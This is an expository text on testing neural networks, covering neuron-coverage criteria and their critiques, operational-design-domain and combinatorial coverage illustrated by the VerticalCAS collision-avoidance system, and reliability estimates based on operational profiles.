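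Surprise coverage starts from a different measurement. For each test input, the tester computes how far the network's internal activity lies from its activity on the training data. Versions of the criterion differ in how they compute this, for instance with a distance or with an estimate of how likely the activity pattern is. The resulting "surprise" has no upper limit, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, chose a lower and an upper bound and divided the interval between them into buckets:

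surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) ÷ (number of buckets)

A suite with full coverage has inputs at every level of strangeness up to the chosen bound. Ordinary images alone would fill only the low buckets.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) objected to thresholds, sections and buckets altogether. A neuron's output is continuous and correlated with those of its neighbours, so a criterion that sorts each neuron's output into ranges separately discards much of what happens in the network. They set out eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it describe continuous outputs precisely, account for correlations, and have no settings for the tester to choose. By their account, their own criterion, NLC (for "neural coverage"), met all eight.

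NLC measures how widely the outputs spread. For a single neuron with output o, this is the variance, E[(o − E[o])²], where E means the average over all tests. For two neurons it is the covariance, E[(o₁ − E[o₁])(o₂ − E[o₂])], which is far from zero when the two outputs rise and fall together or in opposition. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all variances and covariances and divides by m²:

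NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(oᵢ, oⱼ)|

The NLC of the network is the sum of its layers' NLC values. For the three-neuron layer, the first two inputs in the table give an NLC of 0.44, and all three give 0.79. This increase is intended, since the third input adds new behaviour. But 0.79 is not a percentage, and a tester cannot tell from it how much testing is left.

### What a coverage criterion should satisfy

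Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all, because it lacks properties that testers rely on:

- Adding tests never lowers coverage. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- The order in which the tests run makes no difference.
- Coverage has a known maximum, so that testers can set a goal and know when to stop.

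These properties hold automatically for every criterion that counts how many items on a fixed list the tests have reached. Neuron, multisection, boundary, top-k, sign-sign and surprise coverage all work this way, although some items on their lists may be impossible to reach.

NLC scores a suite by the variance of neuron outputs instead of counting items, so adding tests can lower the score. Suppose that two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The larger suite includes every test in the smaller one, but its score is more than a third lower. This can happen often, because a new output lowers the variance whenever it lies within about one standard deviation of the mean, as most outputs usually do.

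Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any new input that doesn't raise the score. The score then never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the tester discards +5 and −5 because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to only 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling the standard test sets 20 times for three image classifiers and computing the repaired NLC each time. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. For the larger and more varied ImageNet collection, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Reshuffling could therefore reverse the ranking of two suites whose scores differ by 5%.

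They also criticise how NLC reduces many numbers to one. A sum of absolute values doesn't show which neurons vary together, so NLC can give the same score to two layers whose neurons are connected in quite different patterns. In all their experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total across layers, so little remains of the "layer-wise" measure that Yuan and colleagues had promised. The critics suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy, as a better summary of a layer, but concede that this would not fix the main defects.

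Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competitor of NLC, but this does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat. Yuan and colleagues' best answer is that developers do not need a maximum, because they can try to raise NLC as far as possible. Kim and colleagues accept this for software that generates tests automatically, apart from the problem of falling scores. Yuan and colleagues' answer does not help a railway engineer who has to decide whether a suite is large enough.

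The three properties are necessary but far from sufficient. Neuron coverage has all of them, yet two inputs can be enough to reach full coverage. A criterion is useful for judging a test suite only if suites with higher coverage find more failures.

### Early evidence on failures

Ma and colleagues offered the first broad evidence for the finer criteria. Using five networks and two image datasets, they generated adversarial examples with four well-known methods and added them to the ordinary test data. Coverage rose, and they concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of detecting defects.

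Usman and colleagues ran a more controlled version on digit networks. They kept each suite at 1,000 images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial examples, which lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to about 89%. Coverage rose for ten of the fourteen criteria and settings they tried. Neuron coverage did not rise at three of its four thresholds.

They then repeated the experiment with a different kind of failure. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, so that the network learned to read any digit with the square as a 7. When they replaced a hundred test images, a tenth of the suite, with marked ones, accuracy again fell to about 90%. This time only five of the fourteen measures rose, and four fell. Neuron coverage and the criteria based on MC/DC did not detect the marked images at any setting.

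Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already given a reason to distrust results from adversarial examples. They argued that such examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse there. If so, a method built to search for adversarial examples will find them regardless of the coverage it reaches. The failures found in earlier experiments would then be due to the search rather than the coverage.

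Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing methods for creating adversarial examples to also reward higher neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected failures and with images that were less natural. Kim and colleagues cite this result as evidence that raising neuron coverage can be counterproductive.

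In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, however, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found some uses for coverage criteria after comparing several of them with several measures of a suite's effectiveness. They concluded that structural criteria and criteria such as surprise coverage complement each other. This supports using more than one criterion, but it does not establish a coverage figure at which a network is safe to use.

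### How to test a coverage criterion

Yuan and colleagues defended coverage, but only of the right kind. An NLC of 0.7 can't be compared with a neuron coverage of 0.5 because the scales differ, so they built test suites whose correct ranking they thought obvious and checked which criteria reproduced it.

One comparison concerned the diversity of three test suites. The first was a standard test set of 10,000 real images. The second contained 10,000 variants of 100 of those images, made by adding random noise. The third contained 100,000 variants made the same way. The real images should score highest, followed by the larger noisy suite and then the smaller one.

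In another comparison, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images in the way that produces adversarial examples, but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. These images should score lower than the full test set, because they caused no new errors and were only a tenth as many. Only NLC scored them lower. They concluded that the other criteria react to the unfamiliar look of altered images and not to failures.

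Kim and colleagues dispute both rankings. They argue that altered images are useful tests because, although they may not cause errors, they lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer. They tested this on 101 networks into which a tool had introduced mistakes typical of developers. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of the faulty networks, and an altered version exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

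Their objection on diversity is less convincing. They compared histograms of neuron outputs and found that noisy copies of 100 random images had nearly the same average histogram as the full test set. But averages can agree even when a suite consists of near-copies of a few inputs. A survey that counted each of 100 well-chosen people a hundred times would also have nearly the right averages, though it would have interviewed only 100 people.

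They are right more generally that coverage differs from the ability to reveal failures, and that a good criterion need not rank suites by the number of failures in them. A suite of only extreme cases may find many failures and still have low coverage, because it leaves out the ordinary cases. Adding adversarial examples and checking whether coverage rises, as Ma and colleagues did, is therefore a weak test of a criterion, even when coverage does rise.

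### Errors or merely new inputs

When adding adversarial examples raises coverage, the cause may be the errors they trigger or simply their unfamiliarity. Ren, Song and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). They tested language models based on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, instead of image classifiers. Lei Ma, one of the team, had led the work on multisection and boundary coverage eight years earlier.

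The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each, both with small changes to letters or words. The model's answer stayed the same for the "noise" version and changed for the "error" version. In one task, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. If coverage responds to errors, the error version should raise it much more than the noise version.

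Errors raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. In models with the same general design as GPT-2 and Llama, adding noise raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points, and adding errors raised it by 22.6. Averaged over all criteria and settings, the difference was about 0.3 percentage points (the abstract gives 0.32%, the detailed results 0.28%). Outside NLC, most of the measurable differences were statistically significant over five repetitions, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to be useful. For the two versions of NLC, Ren and colleagues found no significant difference in any type of model.

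This also changes how to interpret the earlier studies, because harmless alterations might have raised coverage almost as much as the adversarial examples that Ma and colleagues added. Ren and colleagues tested language models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they averaged each neuron's output over all the words of a text, which could hide a failure that depends on one word. But a coverage criterion that detects failures only with a different way of averaging would need its own evidence, and nobody has yet supplied it for models of this kind.

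### What coverage is still good for

Defenders of coverage can reply that it was never meant to count failures, but that it might still show whether a suite is varied and help a program generate better tests. Ren and colleagues examined both uses.

To test the effect of variety, they used Yuan and colleagues' design to compare real texts with suites made of many slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage put the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, where a configuration is one setting of a criterion applied to one model. With text-generation tasks included, the tables show the expected order in 44 of 55. Boundary and strong activation coverage produced it every time. Neuron coverage sometimes failed to at low thresholds, because every suite scored close to 100%.

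They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Part of this result is almost automatic, since under a counting criterion a larger suite has more chances to cover something new. The informative comparison is between 5,000 texts from one class and 5,000 from two, because the suite size stays the same.

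Coverage is more useful before a team labels its data, because with labels it can count the classes directly. A railway company with a million unlabelled images might use coverage to notice that 10,000 of them are near copies of each other, taken on one sunny afternoon, and pay people to label a more varied selection. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar use when a team can afford to label only some of its texts.

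To generate tests, Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and used a program to alter them at random, by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. In the guided versions, the program kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again. Each method produced 10,000 new texts, and the researchers counted how many changed the model's answer.

| Method | Texts that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
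|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined method raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures for the same number of texts. The gain given in the introduction, 3.35%, does not match these results. Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which could easily be due to chance. The combined method took about 265 seconds of extra computing on classification tasks, which is little if failures are hard to find by other means. On text-generation tasks, the extra computing took more than two hours.

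The gain may not all come from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random method altered only the original texts, while the guided methods could alter the same text repeatedly. Repeated alterations are more likely than a single one to change the model's answer, but they are also more likely to change the text's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct. A fairer comparison would let the random method keep and re-alter the same number of texts, chosen without regard to coverage. Until someone makes that comparison, the 29% is best read as an upper estimate of what coverage contributed.

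Pei and colleagues' program searched for inputs that produced high neuron coverage and also made networks disagree, because they thought that coverage alone might not provoke many errors. The disagreements were used to identify failures. The program's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

Usman and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they suggest that coverage indicates how far to trust a network's accuracy, and that developers might prefer the model with the higher coverage. As they acknowledge, a neuron that no test activates may belong to some untested behaviour, in which case the suite needs more tests, or it may do nothing useful, in which case developers could remove it. Developers can tell which case applies by reading an unexecuted line of code, but not by reading a neuron's weights.

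Even a much better criterion would not support a reliability claim by itself. One test can cover a section of a neuron's range, but it reveals very little about how often the network fails there. If the classifier missed one obstacle in 50 among the images that fall into a section, a single test would still pass 98% of the time, and the section would count as covered. The failures that a guided search finds may reveal a weakness that nobody had thought of, but they can overstate how often the model fails. For example, 2,045 failures in 10,000 generated texts do not show that the model will fail on 20% of real ones, because the program selected its inputs for being unusual.

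## Coverage of the conditions a system will meet

Testers can also measure how much of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a system is meant to operate in, a test suite covers. The result is easier to act on than the share of neurons covered. If a suite for the obstacle detector has no images of snow at dusk, engineers know what is missing and can record some. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects developers to show that their tests cover the whole ODD but leaves the method to them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method developed at the German Aerospace Center.

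### From a list to a percentage

Testers first choose parameters, such as light, weather and temperature. They then divide each parameter into bins: day, dusk and night; clear, rain and snow; below 0 °C, 0 to 10 °C and above 10 °C. Taking one bin from each parameter gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Snow does not fall above 10 °C, so the testers remove the three combinations that contain both, which leaves 24. If the suite has at least one test in 18 of these, its coverage is 75%:

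coverage = (remaining combinations that contain at least one test) ÷ (all remaining combinations)

Stefani and colleagues accept a suite as complete only at 100% coverage. Before counting combinations, they merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and examine how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Testers can remove physically impossible combinations. Removing a combination that is only unlikely, such as snow in May, relaxes the criterion and requires the certification authority's agreement. Engineers can use the list of combinations that still lack a test to write new scenarios.

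### Covering every pair

Ten parameters with five bins each have almost ten million combinations. Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, requires only that every combination of values of any t parameters appear in at least one test, whatever values the other parameters take. With t = 2, the tests must include every pair of values from any two different parameters.

Suppose the train's ODD has four parameters with three values each. Full enumeration takes 3⁴ = 81 tests. These nine cover every pair:

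| Test | Light | Weather | Obstacle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | person | near |
| 2 | day | rain | tree | middle |
| 3 | day | snow | rocks | far |
| 4 | dusk | clear | tree | far |
| 5 | dusk | rain | rocks | near |
| 6 | dusk | snow | person | middle |
| 7 | night | clear | rocks | middle |
| 8 | night | rain | person | far |
| 9 | night | snow | tree | near |

For n parameters with v values each, the number of t-way combinations is vᵗ × n! ÷ (t! (n − t)!). Here that is 9 × 6 = 54 pairs, and each test contains six of them, so a suite needs at least nine tests to cover them all. According to NIST, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to vᵗ × log n. Dividing parameters into more bins therefore increases the number of tests much more than adding parameters does. NIST has built suites for more than 2,000 parameters, but it recommends keeping the number of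 values per parameter below about ten.

If the detector always misses people in snow, test 6 exposes the fault. If it misses them only in snow at night, all nine tests pass. Three-way coverage would catch that fault too, but it requires 27 tests.

A small t can be enough because few software failures depend on many parameters. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six. For one web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. If no failure involves more than t parameters, a suite that covers all t-way combinations is in a sense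 as good as an exhaustive one.

This evidence comes from conventional software, where a typical fault is a mishandled condition such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2". The program fails whenever the condition holds, so one test that meets the condition is enough to reveal the fault. A neural network has no such conditions. It might miss 5% of people in snow, and test 6 would probably still pass. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used pairwise combinations to generate varied inputs for deep learning, but that these methods do not model how the combined conditions affect the network's behaviour. T-way coverage is a sensible way to spread a limited number of tests of a learned component, but calling it "effectively exhaustive", as NIST does for ordinary software, would need separate evidence.

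### The VerticalCAS case

VerticalCAS is an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft comes close. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, modelled it on early versions of ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance systems. They computed a table that scores every possible advisory in 36.4 million situations, then trained neural networks to reproduce it. The networks took up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and their advice matched the table's 94.9% of the time.

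Stefani and colleagues used the system's five inputs as its ODD:

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the pilot's aircraft | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical rate of the pilot's aircraft | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

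Multiplying the number of bins for each parameter gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues then collapsed two parameters into a single bin each. Ignoring the previous advisory divides the total by 9, to 6,144,000, and then ignoring the intruder's vertical rate divides that by 32, to 192,000.

Next come two physical constraints. The first removes situations in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. (A near mid-air collision means coming within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally.) If the intruder flies level, the vertical gap closes by at most 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft per second, so with τ seconds left

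largest relevant gap = 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 ft

With ten seconds left, this is 633 ft, and with about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range is included. The second constraint removes situations in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's aircraft is above the intruder and climbing. Together the constraints leave 76,416 combinations.

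Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations as test data. These rows covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after some were removed (2.62%). More than two-thirds of the combinations the simulations had reached were therefore among those removed, probably because the simulated aircraft spent much of their time moving apart after a successful manoeuvre. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low figure was to be expected.

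Coverage would have looked much higher if each parameter had been checked separately. A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), reports such a check on a data set of the same size, with somewhat different ranges and 100 bins per parameter. The data reached 90% of the altitude bins, 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate and all of the bins for time.

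### How safe the reductions are

Stefani and colleagues state that their method removed about 60% of the combinations and preserved every one that matters for safety. The 60% covers only the combinations removed by the physical constraints. Collapsing two parameters had already removed 99.7% of the original total, and no proof supports either collapse.

They ignore the previous advisory because, they say, it only keeps the advice from flipping back and forth and does not describe where the aircraft are. But VerticalCAS uses the previous advisory to select a network. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one per previous advisory, so a single test in a bin leaves eight of them untested there.

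Whether an instruction is safe can depend on the previous advisory. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) mathematically analysed another published set of VerticalCAS networks for level intruders and eight of the nine previous advisories. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", they proved that no instruction from the networks would cause an avoidable near collision. After each of the other six, they found situations in which an instruction would. In one, the system told the pilot to climb, then to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer proved their own, smaller networks safe against level intruders, assuming limits on how pilots accelerate, but they checked all nine networks to do so. If Stefani and colleagues had included the previous advisory, their total would have been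 687,744 combinations, and coverage would have been between 0.29% and 2.62%, depending on how many previous advisories occurred in each bin.

The intruder's vertical rate dropped out because the simulated intruders always flew level, but the ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found near collisions even after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The altitude constraint also assumes a level intruder, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. If both aircraft can move at 3,200 ft/min, the gap closes twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 ft to 1,167 ft. The 2.62% therefore applies only to encounters with level intruders. The simulations reached at most 58,095 of the original 55,296,000 combinations, or about 0.1%.

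The altitude constraint is sound for level intruders, but the second constraint is not. It treats aircraft that are moving apart as safe, but whether they keep moving apart depends on the advice being tested. For example, the constraint removes as non-critical the case of an aircraft that is 200 ft above a level intruder and climbing at 300 ft/min. If a faulty network's advice is to descend at 1,500 ft/min and the pilot complies with an acceleration of a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches the intruder's altitude about ten seconds later.

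The published total of 76,416 is exactly the number of combinations whose bin midpoints satisfy both constraints. Counting by midpoints excludes some bins that lie partly within the altitude limit. Including them would add 1,088 combinations.

Computing time did not require these reductions, at least for tests of the networks alone. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) measured about 46 microseconds per query for their version of VerticalCAS on a workstation's processor. At that speed, querying all 55,296,000 combinations takes about 43 minutes. Simulating whole encounters takes far longer, so the case for a smaller list is stronger there.

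### One test per bin

A bin counts as covered as soon as one test falls into it, but other conditions in the bin may be quite different from the one tested. The bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate are 200 ft/min wide. Two aircraft at opposite ends of such a bin end up 100 ft further apart after 30 seconds, which is the whole vertical margin of a near collision, so one may need to manoeuvre when the other does not.

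Narrower bins reduce the problem, but they lower the coverage figure without any change to the tests or the system. Halving the width of the bins for altitude, vertical rate and time would turn 192,000 combinations into 1,536,000. At the other extreme, a tester who uses one bin per parameter gets 100% coverage from a single test. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without the bin widths and ranges. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins where a parameter matters more for safety, although their case study keeps the widths constant. Its altitude bins are 30 ft high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

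Wiesbrock would stop dividing the domain once a "uniformity hypothesis" is acceptable. In testing, this hypothesis is generally the assumption that the system behaves the same way on all cases in a bin. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, since Pei and colleagues caused a driving network to err just by slightly darkening an image.

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage without bins. Stefani and colleagues describe two such measures. One uses the smallest convex shape that encloses all the tests, so filling a gap in the middle doesn't increase the measured coverage. The other draws a sphere around each test, so the result depends on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. A third approach, estimating how densely the tests lie in each region, is more promising for finding sparsely tested regions.

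For small networks, a proof can replace the single test. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the domain for level intruders into 653,600 cells and used a verification tool to bound the advice each network could give anywhere in each cell, which took 5.54 hours of processor time. This is a much stronger result than one passed test per cell, but these networks had only three inputs and 125 hidden neurons each. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270. The approach does not work for camera images, because nobody can define mathematically which images belong in the bin "person, rain, 200 metres".

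### Too many combinations

Each new parameter multiplies the number of grid points. HorizontalCAS, a related system that advises turns instead of climbs, has 53,792 grid points per network because its developers fixed both aircraft's speeds. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of conditions in the aviation standard would produce about 1.2 billion grid points.

For the three parameters that Stefani and colleagues kept, 6,000 well-chosen tests would cover every pair of bins, compared with 192,000 for every combination. But whether two aircraft collide depends on all three parameters together. An aircraft 500 ft below a level intruder and climbing at 1,500 ft/min reaches the intruder's altitude in 20 seconds, which is dangerous if the closest approach is also 20 seconds away. If it were 10 or 30 seconds away, the aircraft would pass 250 ft below or above the intruder. A pairwise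 suite could include every pair of these values without including the dangerous combination of all three. Here the tester knows the physics and can choose t = 3, but for a system that relies on a camera, it is much harder to know how many conditions interact.

Testers can also divide the domain itself. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), whose work Stefani and colleagues summarise, split an ODD for automated driving into "micro-ODDs" and argue for completeness in each one separately. Splitting reduces the work only if some parameters become irrelevant in a part. In the train example, testing all four parameters both on open track and in tunnels would take 162 combinations, 81 for each. But weather and daylight hardly matter in a tunnel, so the tunnel needs only 9 combinations, and the total falls to 90. Testers must still examine the places where the parts meet, such as a tunnel exit where the camera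 suddenly faces the sun.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof assumed that pilots respond immediately. When they allowed for a three-second delay, they found many situations that could end in a near collision, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. Adding a rule against repeated reversals solved the problem. Pilot delay is not among the five parameters of the VerticalCAS ODD, so a suite could reach 100% coverage without testing any late responses.

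Writing the list more systematically can help. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, start from a description of how people will use the system and derive the parameters from it step by step. For collision avoidance, this produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier attempts, one that includes the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Teams at one institute arrived at quite different lists for the same kind of system, which suggests that no list should be taken as final.

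Schäfer and Cichon reduce the dependence on lists differently, by representing obstacles as generic volumes instead of naming each kind. A railway could require tests with objects of every size from a suitcase to a lorry, which would cover a fallen wardrobe even if nobody had thought of one. This works well for a sensor that measures shape, but a camera-based classifier may also react to colour and texture, which the volumes do not capture.

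Testers can also derive the parameters from the data with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Ideally, each number represents one feature, such as stroke thickness in a handwritten digit. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides the range of each number into k equally probable sections and requires a test in every combination of sections. With ten numbers and three sections for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

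Input Distribution Coverage, also called Input Domain Coverage, applies t-way coverage to these learned features instead. *TEASMA* (2023) credits the method to Dola and colleagues. In the same example, pairwise coverage involves only 405 pairs. The method can distinguish images that meet the same conditions on the written list, such as two images of a person in the rain at 200 metres, one in a yellow jacket and the other in grey against grey gravel. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on the network's neurons.

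Testers cannot control which features the autoencoder learns, and a feature may not correspond to anything a person could name. If a gap appears, engineers may therefore not know what to photograph. *TEASMA* notes that the method also works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. If that data contains no snow, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and the gap goes undetected. The autoencoder is also a separate network from the classifier, which may respond to a detail that the autoencoder discards. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method and want to add coverage of the tested network's internal representation.

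### Necessary but not sufficient

Complete coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour. Christensen and colleagues trained VerticalCAS networks on all of the roughly 36 million points in the table and then tested them on every one. The networks still gave the wrong advice at about 2.2% of the points, or more than 800,000. Because the table contains the right answers, they could store a correction for each error, and the combined system agrees with the table at every point. Between points, the system rounds to the nearest one, and they offer no guarantee that the advice there suits the actual situation. Few systems have such a table. If an obstacle detector has a known error in one image, correcting it still leaves countless similar images that nobody has checked.

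Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They compare it with a model from software engineering in which a test detects a fault only if the test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first condition. They suggest planting faults to find out whether the tests in a bin would detect them.

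Whether coverage is necessary depends on the claim. A claim that a system is safe throughout its ODD requires evidence from every part of the ODD, but a failure rate averaged over real use does not require a test in every bin, because a large random sample will miss mainly the rare ones. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, and the airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. They then analyzed the network mathematically and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the domain. The test flight had not revealed these actions because they led to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

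## Testing in proportion to real use

A suite that covers every listed condition can still give the wrong failure rate. Wiesbrock's two testers measured accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same classifier because they used different mixes of cats and dogs. Neither has to repeat the test, because they can weight the results for cats (95%) and dogs (85%) by the real mix in Germany:

accuracy in use = 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

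To make this correction, a tester needs the real ratio and the separate results for each animal, not just the overall score of 94%.

Combinatorial suites have the same problem, because the method determines how often each condition appears. A third of the tests in the nine-test suite for the train show snow, whatever the climate. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tried such suites on a system that detects objects in everyday photographs. They selected images to cover all pairs, triples or quadruples of conditions, and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. None of the combinatorial selections reproduced the developer's quality figures, and the stricter the criterion, the less the selected images resembled the data as a whole.

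### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem well before neural networks became common. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993), at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a systematic way to determine a system's operational profile, which is a description of how the system will be used, and proposed dividing development and testing effort according to that profile. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used functions have already had the most tests.

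Training slides by Musa (1999) show part of an operational profile for a telephone system. Answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of its operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. Another slide on the same system, *A. Allocate test cases to operations based on operational profile* (1999), accordingly allocates 15% of the test cases to fax calls.

Unlike a telephone company, which can count its calls, a railway has no record of the people who have stood on its tracks. A claim about missed obstacles must reflect the conditions in which obstacles appear, which the general weather record only approximates. If it snows 5% of the time, but people walk on the track half as often when it does, 2.6% of the people on the track will be there in snow.

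A list of probabilities also leaves out the order of events. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a usage model that includes this order. Testers list the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the next, then draw whole sequences from the model. Testing isolated inputs would not be enough to find failures like those of Teuber and colleagues' airship, which occurred only under particular sequences of gusts.

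### A failure rate from small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, built a reliability model on the operational profile. They divide the input space into cells and make two estimates for each cell: Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls into it, and λᵢ, the probability that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The probability of misclassification for a random input is then

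λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

With invented numbers for the train and only three cells, the sum looks like this:

| Cell | Share of use | Obstacles missed in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Rain | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Snow | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.7% |

A suite with the same number of images in each cell would measure 8.3%, three times too high. The last column also shows where improvement would help. Snow is 14 times less common than clear weather but causes more misses.

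Zhao and colleagues use cells far smaller than "snow", so that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. They rely on the observation that, in common image collections, two images from different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance, 2r. If the cells are narrower than r, one labelled image gives the correct answer for its whole cell. A tester can then generate any number of slight variations and count the errors without labelling them. To estimate how often each cell occurs, they use kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around every data point collected from real use and adds it all up. These data points don't need labels.

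The model was tried on an artificial problem with points of two classes on a square, which was divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often points fell in it raised the rate to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where points were also most common.

However, the classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%. If those data followed the profile, as assumed in the model, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. The gap was wider on a second problem with sparse data (8.0% against 0.83%) and narrower on a third with dense data (0.79% against 0.52%). Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to classifiers that are unusually stable under small changes. Their treatment of empty cells is a likelier cause. Where a cell contains no labelled point,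 they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell is scored as perfect there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where such regions exist.

The published 97.5% upper bound for the first problem, 0.4899%, is also suspiciously close to the estimate. With the listed variance, the formula gives 0.88%. It gives the published bound only if the listed variances are really standard deviations. Even 0.88% is less than half the test error.

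Testing cell by cell is harder with images. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into just two sections yields about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder and evaluated only the most probable cells. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they estimated an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set. Evaluating the 23,000 cells one after another, at 6.74 seconds each, would take about 43 hours.

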